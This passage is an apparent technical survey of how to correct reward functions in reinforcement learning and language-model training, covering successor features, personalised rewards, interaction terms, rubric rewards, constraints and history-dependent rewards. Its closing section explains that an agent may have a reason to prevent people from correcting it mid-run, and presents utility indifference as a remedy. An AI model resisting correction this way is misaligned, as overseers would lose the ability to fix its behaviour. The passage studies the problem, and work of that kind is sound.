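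They compared this pair with the more usual one, in which each policy gets a reward for one colour and is indifferent to the other. Their pair did well on all 17 combinations of weights. The usual pair failed when one colour carried a penalty, presumably because neither policy had learned to avoid anything. A base agent that has never had a reason to avoid something is in the same position when a correction penalises that thing.

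The proof assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, that each feature is either zero or a fixed amount, that the agent can collect each feature without the others, and that it maximises total undiscounted reward. The two rooms violate the second assumption because their features take several values. The recommended pair of policies would go for green and red there, and GPI would still miss yellow. Alegre and colleagues found that the method did poorly on a version of the four-room task with discounted rewards, which they attribute to the discounting.

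An agent can also manage with fewer stored policies if it varies the weights from state to state. In the Option Keyboard, an additional policy, which the agent must also train, chooses the weights to give GPI in each state. With only the green and red policies stored, the agent could use weights of (−1, −1) at the doors, which makes B look less bad than A, and then (1, 1) inside B, which selects yellow. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) gives an algorithm for choosing the stored policies in this case. The algorithm needed far fewer stored policies than GPI-based methods to act optimally on new tasks, and its advantage grew with the number of features.

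### Corrections that no feature records

No choice of weights can express a correction about something the features leave out. If the base reward is the only feature in the two rooms, the designer has one weight to adjust, and the agent takes green whenever that weight is positive. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this dependence on features chosen in advance as one of the two main limitations of successor features. The other is that they don't directly give an optimal policy for a new reward.

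The 2018 paper extends the earlier bound to this case. Let $r$ be the true corrected reward and $r_i$ the closest reward that the features can express. Then

$$\max_{s,a} \big|Q^* - Q^\pi\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\lVert r - r_i \rVert_\infty + \min_j \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert_\infty + \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference on any single step and $r_j$ is the reward on which stored policy $j$ trained. The first term is new and measures the part of the correction that the features miss. The proof counts this part twice, once for its effect on the best achievable value and once for its effect on the value of the GPI policy. With a discount of 0.99, a missing part of just 0.1 per step adds 20 to the bound.

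In practice the loss can be much smaller. Barreto and colleagues repeated the experiment in the three-dimensional room with base tasks that couldn't distinguish hats from balloons, then tested the agent on tasks where those objects had different rewards. Performance fell on some tasks, but generally not by much.

They also warn that features able to express every reward don't guarantee good behaviour. If each base task penalised one kind of object instead of rewarding it, the features would still express the same range of rewards. But standing still would be optimal in every base task, so GPI would have no useful policy to draw on when a new task required collecting objects.

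A designer who notices a missing feature can add it. In the driving example from the first section, the new feature might be the number of seconds cars spend stopped on a ramp. The agent then has to learn how much stopped time each stored policy would cause.

Often nobody has named the feature missing from a robot's reward. A person sees the robot do something wrong and pushes its arm away. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes any finite list of features as a truncation of the infinite list that a complete reward would need, and studies how a robot can learn a missing feature from people. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that a robot should not use its existing features to explain a push that matches none of them.

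### Features for individual preferences

People who use the same language model often want different things from it, and the usual training fits one reward to all of them. If 51 per cent prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, a single reward will leave nearly half of them dissatisfied. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead give each person $h$ the reward

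$$r_h(x,y) = \phi(x,y) \cdot w_h$$

for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Everyone shares the features, and each person has their own weights. The difference between one person's weights and the average person's weights then defines a correction term, $\phi \cdot (w_h - \bar{w})$.

Raters compare pairs of responses, and a neural network learns the features and each rater's weights together from those comparisons, so nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the system freezes the features and fits only the weights, using logistic regression on a few of that user's comparisons. The analysis shows that adding raters helps more than collecting more comparisons from the same raters. With a fixed set of raters, some error can remain however many pairs each one compares.

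To test the method, they invented users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The network was given only the users' choices, not the properties. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

They also took an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters, and refitted only its last layer to each new user. This did no better than leaving the model unadjusted. Its features had apparently lost information about how people differ, and new weights couldn't recover it. A correction to an existing reward model could fail for the same reason, even if the designer has plenty of data about what users want.

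The invented users had preferences that were exactly linear in the 13 properties, so the 70 per cent doesn't measure how well the method would suit real people. A second test came closer to that by replacing the invented users with existing reward models, each trained on real people's judgements. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases when given 50 comparisons from a previously unseen reward model.

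Barreto and colleagues suggest passing a new user's weights to a method such as GPI, which could adapt the language model's behaviour immediately. In their own experiment, they took the simpler approach of using the personal reward to pick the best of up to 40 finished responses. The invented users preferred these picks to those made with the ordinary reward model, and the advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from. But this approach can only select among responses that the unadapted models already produce. It also still assumes that each feature has a fixed value to a person, regardless of the other features. The formula therefore can't represent someone who enjoys jokes only in short answers, unless one of the learned features happens to record short answers with jokes.

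## What if the correction depends on what the agent already values?

A correction sometimes depends on something the base reward already covers. For example, dishonesty may matter only if the agent completes its task. A designer can still write this correction as an added term, but that term has to depend on both task completion and honesty, because the sum of a task term and a separate honesty term can't express it.

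### The test with gambles

In utility theory, each outcome has a number, its utility, and a person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. An outcome usually has several attributes, such as whether the agent completed the task and whether it was honest. Utility is additive if it is a sum of one term per attribute:

$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = u_1(x_1) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

Peter Fishburn proved in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) that utility takes this additive form if the person is indifferent between certain pairs of gambles. He pointed out that most procedures for rating people or products rely on this condition, often implicitly. The condition is now called additive independence, and a standard reference is Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013;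 first presented in 1995) defines it to mean that the person's preferences depend only on the probabilities of each attribute taken separately, not on correlations between attributes.

For two attributes that can each be good or bad, the test compares two gambles. In the first, there is an even chance that both attributes are good or both are bad. In the second, exactly one attribute is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Each attribute is good half the time in both gambles, so a person with additive preferences is indifferent between them. Someone who prefers the first gamble treats the attributes as complements, and someone who prefers the second treats them as substitutes.

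In an example from Bacchus and Grove, being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. A gamble with equal chances of both and neither is then worth 2.5, while a gamble with equal chances of only health and only wealth is worth 1.5, so health and wealth are complements.

### A correction for dishonesty

Suppose an agent negotiates contracts, and the designer cares about dishonesty only when it wins the agent a contract. The base reward is 10 for a contract, regardless of how the agent wins it.

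| Outcome | Target | Base reward | Exact correction | Base reward with −15 for any dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task done honestly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Task done dishonestly | −5 | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| Task not done, honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task not done, dishonest | 0 | 0 | 0 | −15 |

Under the target values, the first gamble is worth 5 and the second is worth −2.5, so the preferences are not additive. The exact correction adds a reward of −15 when the task is done dishonestly, so it depends on both attributes.

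With a penalty on dishonesty alone, an agent that can choose freely among the four outcomes will still do the task honestly. But if the agent has already lied, the penalty applies whether or not it wins the contract, so winning is worth 10 more than stopping, and it continues. Under the target values it should stop, since stopping is worth 0 and winning is worth −5. A larger penalty on dishonesty would not change this.

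The target reward can always be written as the base reward plus a correction defined on whole outcomes, because the correction is just the target minus the base. It can be written as a sum of separate terms for each concern only if the preferences pass the test. Doubling the difference in value between the two gambles gives the size of the missing interaction, which here is 15, the penalty on the combination.

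### Later changes and separate corrections

If the contract becomes more valuable and the base reward rises to 20, the old correction leaves dishonest success at +5. A designer who still thinks dishonest success is worth −5 has to change the correction to −25. A conditional rule that gives the base reward for honest work and −5 for dishonest work would not need to change.

Another designer might think dishonest success is always worth 15 less than honest success, in which case the old correction is still right. Both views fit the original table. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the designer what should happen if the task's value changes.

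Corrections that people make separately can also interact. Suppose an agent that deletes old files can protect the user by making a backup or by asking first. Either precaution alone is worth 10 and the two together are worth 11, but asking takes time that the user values at 3. One team adds a bonus of 10 for backups, and another adds the same bonus for asking. Either bonus would work by itself. With both bonuses, the agent earns 10 for only making a backup and 17 for also asking, after subtracting 3 for the user's time. It therefore takes both precautions every time, although together they are worth only 8 to the user after that subtraction, and a backup alone is worth 10.

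### Thresholds and strict priority

Some concerns act as thresholds. Developers often score a language model's responses with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a category of "essential" criteria, which are critical facts or safety checks whose omission invalidates the response. If the reward adds up points, a response that omits a safety check loses only the points for that check. Points for style and extra detail can make up the loss, unless the check has more weight than everything else combined.

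Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that the common practice of summing points gives the same reward to different patterns of satisfied criteria. They instead treat the pattern as evidence about a single underlying quality, much as some exams estimate ability from which questions a student got right. Their method assumes that meeting a criterion always counts in a response's favour. That assumption fails for the dishonest negotiator, because completing the task counts against that agent.

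With strict priority, no single number can represent the preferences in general. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs any gain elsewhere. This violates continuity, one of the four classical axioms of expected utility. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is the disaster, no such gamble exists, because any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B.

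Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other axioms can be represented by lists of numbers. The first number determines the preference, and later numbers only break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when there is a single disastrous outcome. The first measures the probability of avoiding it, and the second measures everything else. A correction of this kind is a new number ranked above the base reward, so the designer can't add it to that reward.

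A large penalty only approximates giving strict priority to avoiding disaster. With a penalty of 10,000, the agent still accepts a one-in-a-million risk of disaster for any gain above 0.01. In an illustration by Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent with a finite penalty cuts through an unsafe region to reach its target sooner, while an agent with strict priority goes around.

They acknowledge that a single reward may be enough if the environment is known and fixed. For example, suppose the risks of any two policies are either equal or differ by at least one in a thousand, and the task is never worth more than 10. Any penalty above 10,000 then gives the same choices as strict priority. Nayebi (2025) takes a similar approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, with large gaps between the weights on deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and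 the task. The task reward is bounded because a large enough task reward could otherwise outweigh any of the others.

Strict priority can also make an agent useless. If a delivery robot gives strict priority to avoiding collisions, even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs any number of deliveries, so the robot will probably never leave the depot. Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict priority suits only objectives that can't be traded off, and that such objectives may be less common in practice.

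### Adding an interaction term

For complements, substitutes and cases like the dishonest negotiator, the designer can add a feature that records the combination. The reward is then a weighted sum of features again, so methods that need a reward linear in its features still work. The main drawback is the number of terms. Ten yes-or-no concerns need 10 terms when scored separately, but they form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible outcomes.

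Bacchus and Grove show how to limit the number of terms. The designer draws a line between two attributes if the correlation between them matters even when all the others are held fixed. Utility is then a sum with one term for each group of attributes that are all connected to each other, where no other attribute could be added to the group. If honesty interacts with completing the task, and completing the task interacts with speed, but honesty and speed don't interact, two terms are enough. If all three pairs interact, the method gives one term for all three attributes, even when three simpler terms for the pairs would be enough.

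A weaker condition, utility independence, also saves work. It requires that preferences over gambles on one attribute stay the same at every fixed level of the other. Ralph Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) derives general forms for utility under such conditions, including the additive form as a special case. Health and wealth satisfy the condition in both directions, and their utility is the product of a health factor and a wealth factor, minus 1. The health factor is 3 if health is good and 1 if it is bad, and the wealth factor is 2 if wealth is high and 1 if it is low, so having both is worth 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. The dishonest negotiator fails the condition, because completing the task is good after honest work and bad after dishonest work.

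In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested an interaction term on a language model that solves maths problems. They wanted correct answers of at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table compares separate rewards of 1 for correctness and length with a version that gives the length reward only to correct answers.

| Answer | Separate rewards | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
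| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With separate rewards, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. Within about 100 training steps, a smaller model learned to keep its answers short, and its accuracy fell at first. In the main test model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, even though a lower weight should put more emphasis on accuracy. The share changed clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

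They also compared their own training method, GDPO, with a widely used one, GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question, adds up each answer's rewards and rescales the totals within the group. If there are only two answers, totals of 0 and 1 give the same training signal as totals of 0 and 2. GDPO rescales each reward separately before adding them.

| Training on AIME | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
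|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The interaction term raised accuracy under both methods but also produced more long answers. On the easier MATH benchmark, it did not improve accuracy. It made the effect of the weights more predictable there, since lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies rewards for a similar reason. If the rewards were added, a model could make up for poor reasoning with a good final answer.

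Developers can also avoid a fixed sum by training on one group of criteria at a time. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this with medical questions in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, and their largest model scored 0.788, compared with 0.762 for training on the weighted sum. This doesn't show that the criteria interact, because the gain could occur even if people's preferences were perfectly additive. The researchers attribute it partly to the fact that an average varies less between responses than its parts do, which weakens the training signal.

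### Transforming rewards before adding them

Another repair is to change the scale of each reward before adding it to the others. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) start from reward models trained on people's comparisons of responses. In these models, the probability that a person prefers a response with reward $r_1$ to one with reward $r_2$ is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. They call a response "good" in some respect if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response, so the probability that a response with reward $r$ is good is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of the reference response.

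With a KL penalty at temperature 1, a reward of $\log p$ multiplies a response's probability by $p$. If $p$ is the probability that the response is good in every respect, this is the reward the designer wants. If judgements of the different properties are independent for any given response, $p$ is the product of the separate probabilities and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

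Their example compares a response that is fairly good on two properties with one that is excellent on one and mediocre on the other.

| Response | Chance of being good on each | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of being good on both | Sum of transformed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 and 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| Uneven | 0.45 and 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 | −0.81 |

Measured relative to the references, the two responses have the same total raw reward. Training on the transformed rewards multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the uneven one by about 1.8. Each transformed reward is at most zero, so an excellent score on one property can't cancel a failure on the other.

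Wang and colleagues say that without the independence assumption, the separate rewards are not enough to calculate the chance that a response is good on both properties. If a response has a 50 per cent chance of being good on each property, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent.

The transformed rewards are still a sum of one term per concern, so they can't represent the dishonest negotiator's target values. The transformation reduces the value of improving a concern that is already well satisfied, but the reduction doesn't depend on the other concern, so an agent that had already lied would still gain by winning the contract.

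Wang and colleagues trained a language model to be helpful and harmless, and counted a response as a success if it scored above the original model's median on both. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. It did better even when the model stayed close to the original and had little chance to exploit errors in the rewards. They attribute that part of the gain to the "both must hold" effect.

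The main difficulty is choosing the references. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine that prompt's rewards only up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect training with raw rewards, but it changes the result when a logarithm is applied. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt to estimate a suitable reference. When they instead used zero as the reference for every prompt, the model did worse than with no transformation.

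In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) replaced the references with a fixed threshold. Gains above the threshold count for less and less, and each point lost below it counts double. They applied this to the harmlessness reward of a small model. The resulting model won 75 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties against a model trained on the plain sum, and 52 per cent of the helpfulness ones.

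The results depended heavily on the settings. When each point below the threshold counted once instead of twice, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7 per cent because the model started dodging questions. This is surprising, since a lighter penalty for harm should leave more room for helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also searched for the best settings for their transformation but weighted the two rewards equally in the plain sum, so some of the improvement may have come from tuning.

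## Which corrections cannot be written as a reward on single steps?

A Markov reward scores each step by itself, so it can't express a correction that depends on several steps together, such as a rule that two choices must match or a limit on average harm. Many such corrections can be expressed if the agent keeps a record of what has happened so far, but the record makes learning harder.

### Rankings that no step reward can produce

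A policy's expected return is a weighted sum over steps,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Every Markov reward therefore ranks policies by a linear function of their visit counts. A correction term changes the weights in this function but can't make it nonlinear.

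Suppose an agent writes dates in two files. Either the day or the month may come first, as long as both files use the same order. Writing the day first earns a reward of $a$ in the first file and $c$ in the second, and writing the month first earns $b$ and $d$. The two consistent policies earn $a+c$ and $b+d$, and the two inconsistent ones earn $a+d$ and $b+c$. Each pair adds up to $a+b+c+d$, so no choice of the four rewards makes both consistent policies earn more than both inconsistent ones.

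*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* has a counterexample with the same structure, and another in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. In both cases the designer could pick one acceptable policy and reward only that. But an agent trained to put the day first everywhere would not help someone whose first file already puts the month first.

The paper considers three kinds of task, in which a designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs of a fixed length. Either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express, and some of these still cannot be expressed if the designer can also choose the discount or the transition probabilities.

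Whether a correction can be written as a reward on single steps can depend on how strictly the reward has to match the task. Suppose every combination of date formats in two files is acceptable except month-first in both. If the three acceptable policies must tie for best, any reward on single steps makes the fourth policy tie with them. If the acceptable policies only have to beat the fourth, a penalty of 1 for each month-first file is enough, because they earn 0, −1 and −1 while the fourth earns −2.

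A designer can use linear programming to check whether a suitable reward exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, the paper's algorithm computes the visit counts of each one and of every other policy that differs from one of them by a single action. All acceptable policies must have the same return, and each neighbouring policy must have a return at least $\epsilon$ lower. The algorithm then finds the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\epsilon$ is above zero, those rewards express the task, and subtracting the base reward gives the correction term. Otherwise no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

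The algorithm runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any value. In nearly all tests on small random environments, most with four states and three actions, some of the randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies could not be expressed by any reward. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the policies in them became less alike.

The algorithm also extends to several environments that share the same states and actions. But a task can have a suitable reward in each environment and still have no single reward that works in all of them.

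### What the axioms rule out

Bowling and colleagues trace this kind of failure to their axiom about time, which says that an earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows but can't reverse it. In the date example, the second file should use whichever date format the first file used, so one of the two possible first steps must reverse the preference between formats, which the axiom rules out.

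The four classical axioms exclude other goals. The completeness axiom requires the designer to rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this prevents a reward from representing goals that people consider incomparable. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example, since having no preference between them is different from valuing them equally.

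In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, an agent may need a reward multiplier in addition to the reward. This multiplier, or discount, is the factor by which a step weakens later preferences. The preferences determine the multiplier, so correcting them can change it. If a designer decides that nothing after the user logs out should count, the multiplier for logging out must become zero. Adding a reward to that step doesn't change the multiplier, so the designer has to change the multiplier as well.

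### Concerns with different discount rates

A base reward and a correction may also need different discount factors. For example, a correction for slow damage to a machine might have to count effects much further in the future than the task reward does. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what can go wrong, using an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5 per day, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

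| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent makes the same calculation every day, it will always play, which is the worst plan in the table.

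Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires the individual and combined preferences to satisfy the classical axioms, and today's preferences about tomorrow to match the preferences held tomorrow. He also requires that two plans with equal value under every separate concern have equal combined value. These conditions make the combined value a weighted sum of the separate values. If two plans are equal under the first concern, only the second affects the choice, so a day's delay must weaken the combined preference by the second concern's discount. Likewise, if the plans are equal under the second concern, the delay must weaken the preference by the first concern's discount. Both can hold only if the two discounts are equal.

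He fixes this by recording one extra number per concern, which lets the weights change over time. Each concern's weight shrinks at its own rate, so measured from the first day, play on the second day is worth 0.25 and work is worth 0.27. The agent plays once and then works, as planned.

The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis therefore suggests letting old preferences fade. In his example, the agent gradually comes to value playing one day in ten. If the first day's preferences stay in force, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's standards. If old preferences have no force, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635. If they fade slowly, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. A designer who expects to correct the agent again would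 probably want some fading.

### Fairness, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all policies, rather than a choice of the best one. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

A Markov reward can rank policies the same way as a rule that combines several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards also gives that ranking. This excludes maximising the return of whoever is worst off. Suppose an agent serves two users and each action benefits one of them. With equal weights, every way of dividing the benefits ties, including giving everything to one user, while with unequal weights the favoured user gets everything. A Markov reward also cannot express strict priority between rewards or a count of how many targets the agent meets, apart from degenerate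 cases such as targets that every policy meets.

The next class of tasks involves risk. A designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this preference with a curve that flattens as returns grow, such as a square root, under which the certain return is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward has a return that equals the square root of another reward's return on every run. The same is true of any other non-linear transformation that preserves the order of runs. Their proof assumes a discount of at least 0.5, which nearly all applications satisfy.

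A reward on single steps may still work in a particular environment. In the two rooms, each run ends with a single prize, so the designer could replace each prize's reward with its square root. But this requires knowing the environment in advance, and the new reward could be wrong in an environment where the agent collects several prizes.

An example from Bowling and colleagues shows why an agent may need memory when the designer penalises variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, which is better when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. The agent can follow this second policy only if the state records the first reward.

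Skalse and Abate's last class is modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do rather than what it does, such as "You should always be able to return to the start." For any known environment, the designer can write an ordinary reward that gives the right ranking by listing the states from which the agent can't return and penalising them. But except in trivial cases, no single reward works in every environment. Suppose a delivery robot is penalised for going through a door that locks behind it. If someone wedges that door open, the penalty becomes pointless, and if other doors start to lock, the robot has no penalty for going through them.

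A designer might want a modal correction because it can still work when a simulation has errors. A robot that avoids only unsafe states may stay close to them, and a small difference between the simulator and the real world could cause an accident. If the robot also avoids states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one, it has a margin for error.

### A limit on average harm

Limits on average harm, cost or resource use are common in engineering, and a fixed penalty doesn't generally enforce them. Suppose a fast policy earns 10 a day and causes 1 unit of harm, while a slow policy earns 4 and causes none. If average harm may not exceed 0.5, it is best to use each policy half the time, which earns 7 a day and exactly meets the limit.

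| Penalty per unit of harm | Fast | Slow | What a plain maximiser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Always fast, which breaks the limit |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | Indifferent between all mixtures |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | Always slow, which earns 3 less than the best mixture |

At a penalty of 6, the best mixture ties with every other mixture, including always choosing the fast policy. An entropy-regularised agent choosing between the two policies would mix them equally at this penalty, but a small error in the penalty could make it miss the target. At a temperature of 0.1, a penalty of 5.9 would make it choose the fast policy 73 per cent of the time.

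*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the agent spends as little time in them as it can. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies tie.

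The right penalty still gives the right value for the best policy. If the penalty of 6 applies only to harm above 0.5, and harm below 0.5 earns a matching credit, then the fast policy is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the slow policy is worth 4 + 3 = 7. Because the two policies tie, the designer learns that 7 is achievable but not which policy achieves it.

A limit of this kind also violates two of the classical axioms, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example. The designer prefers the slow policy to the fast one because fast breaks the limit. Independence requires this preference to hold when each policy is mixed equally with the same third option. If that option is the slow policy, slow mixed with slow still earns 4, but fast mixed with slow earns 7 within the limit, so the preference reverses. Continuity requires some gamble between the best mixture and the fast policy to be exactly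 as good as the slow policy. No such gamble exists, because adding any chance of the fast policy to the best mixture breaks the limit.

### Adding memory to the state

If the state includes the harm so far, the reward for an action can depend on how much of the allowance the agent has used. The most recent version of this idea is by Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. Their agent records the accumulated excess $z$. In the example, a fast day adds 0.5 to $z$ and a slow day subtracts 0.5. The reward for each step is

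$$r(s,a) + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the excess after the step.

This looks like potential-based shaping, and the intermediate terms cancel in the same way. But here the potential at the end of the run isn't zero. The agent's total reward is the ordinary total minus $\Phi$ of the final excess, so the term that remains works as a penalty for breaking the limit. Yu and colleagues use a potential that is zero when there is no excess, rises slowly at first and then becomes a straight line:

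$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0, & z \le 0,\\ \Lambda z^2/(2W), & 0 < z \le W,\\ \Lambda (z - W/2), & z > W. \end{cases}$$

The slope reaches its maximum, the constant $\Lambda$, when the excess reaches $W$. Because the slope is capped, the reward for a single step stays bounded however large the excess becomes.

Suppose $\Lambda$ is 12, $W$ is 10 and the run lasts 1,000 days. Replacing a slow day with a fast one adds 6 to the reward and 1 to the final excess. The agent keeps replacing slow days until the penalty for another unit of excess reaches 6, which happens at an excess of 5. It uses the fast policy on 505 days, so average harm is 0.505. A longer run would have the same total excess, so its average harm would be closer to the limit.

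The agent must learn what to do for every level of excess as well as in every original state. For a run of 10,000 steps, the algorithm uses about 4 million levels, and a run ten times as long takes roughly 300 times as much computation. In return, Yu and colleagues prove that the total excess and the total loss of reward grow only with the square root of the run's length, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm is the first computationally efficient one with this guarantee for such a broad class of environments. It requires a finite number of states, a known reward and harm for each action, and a known margin below the limit.

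Each additional limit requires its own record. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) keeps a running total for each limited quantity, such as fuel or risk, and penalises runs that exceed any limit. The number of possible combinations of these totals grows quickly with the number of limits.

Other corrections need different records. For the date task, the agent needs to record only the order used in the first file. For risk, it can record its return so far. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, mention recent work that uses this running total for goals like keeping a return within a range. In each case, the designer must know in advance what the agent should record.

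### Adjusting the penalty during operation

Instead of recording the excess directly, the agent can change the penalty as it goes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train an agent to act well for every possible penalty. During operation, the penalty rises whenever harm is above the limit and falls whenever it is below:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{harm} - 0.5)\big),$$

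where $\eta$ is the step size. In the example, the agent uses the fast policy until the penalty passes 6. It then switches back and forth, and its average harm approaches 0.5.

The penalty acts as memory because, unless it reaches zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the accumulated excess. The updates have to continue for as long as the agent runs, because if a designer froze the penalty at its latest value, the agent would use either the fast policy or the slow policy forever.

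The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. If the penalty starts at zero, the agent accumulates an excess harm of about 6 before it starts to alternate when the step size is 1, and about 60 when it is 0.1. But a smaller step size $\eta$ improves the guarantee on reward. The agent's long-run average reward falls short of the best possible by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $B$ is the largest gap between one step's harm and the limit. In the example, this bound is 0.125 a day for a step size of 1 and 0.0125 for a step size of 0.1. If early harm is dangerous, the designer could start with a high penalty and accept some lost reward.

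In a simulated test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

Many older methods adjust the penalty while the agent is learning, without training it on all penalties in advance. The agent then has to relearn its behaviour each time the penalty crosses a threshold. In the problem with three places, the delay from relearning allowed larger temporary violations, and the designer could not safely keep the policy that the agent had at the end of training.

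### Rewarding whole histories

The most general repair is to let the reward depend on everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues note that if preferences satisfy the four classical axioms, there is a utility $u$ for each history, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility that it causes:

$$r(\text{step}; h) = u(h \text{ followed by the step}) - u(h).$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. In the date example, the agent could receive a reward of 1 when it finishes the second file, only if the formats match. A designer can add this kind of correction to any base reward.

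The drawback is the number of histories. With ten possible combinations of observation and action at each step, there are 10 billion ten-step histories, and the agent will never see most of them. Bowling and colleagues say that an agent with limited memory may not even be able to compute the reward.

A history contains the information needed to apply a limit on average harm within one long run. But if the limit applies to the average across many separate runs, the preferences still violate independence and continuity, so no utility for individual histories can represent them.

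### Correcting an agent while it is acting

Sometimes people want to stop or correct an agent partway through a run. If the agent expects to earn less after the correction, as measured by its present reward, it has a reason to prevent it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed an added term that removes this reason. If the correction doesn't happen, the agent's utility stays the same. If it does, the utility becomes

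$$u - U(\text{corrected}) + U(\text{not corrected}),$$

where each $U$ is the utility the agent would expect in that case, given the same history up to that point. The agent expects the same total in both cases, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a correction.

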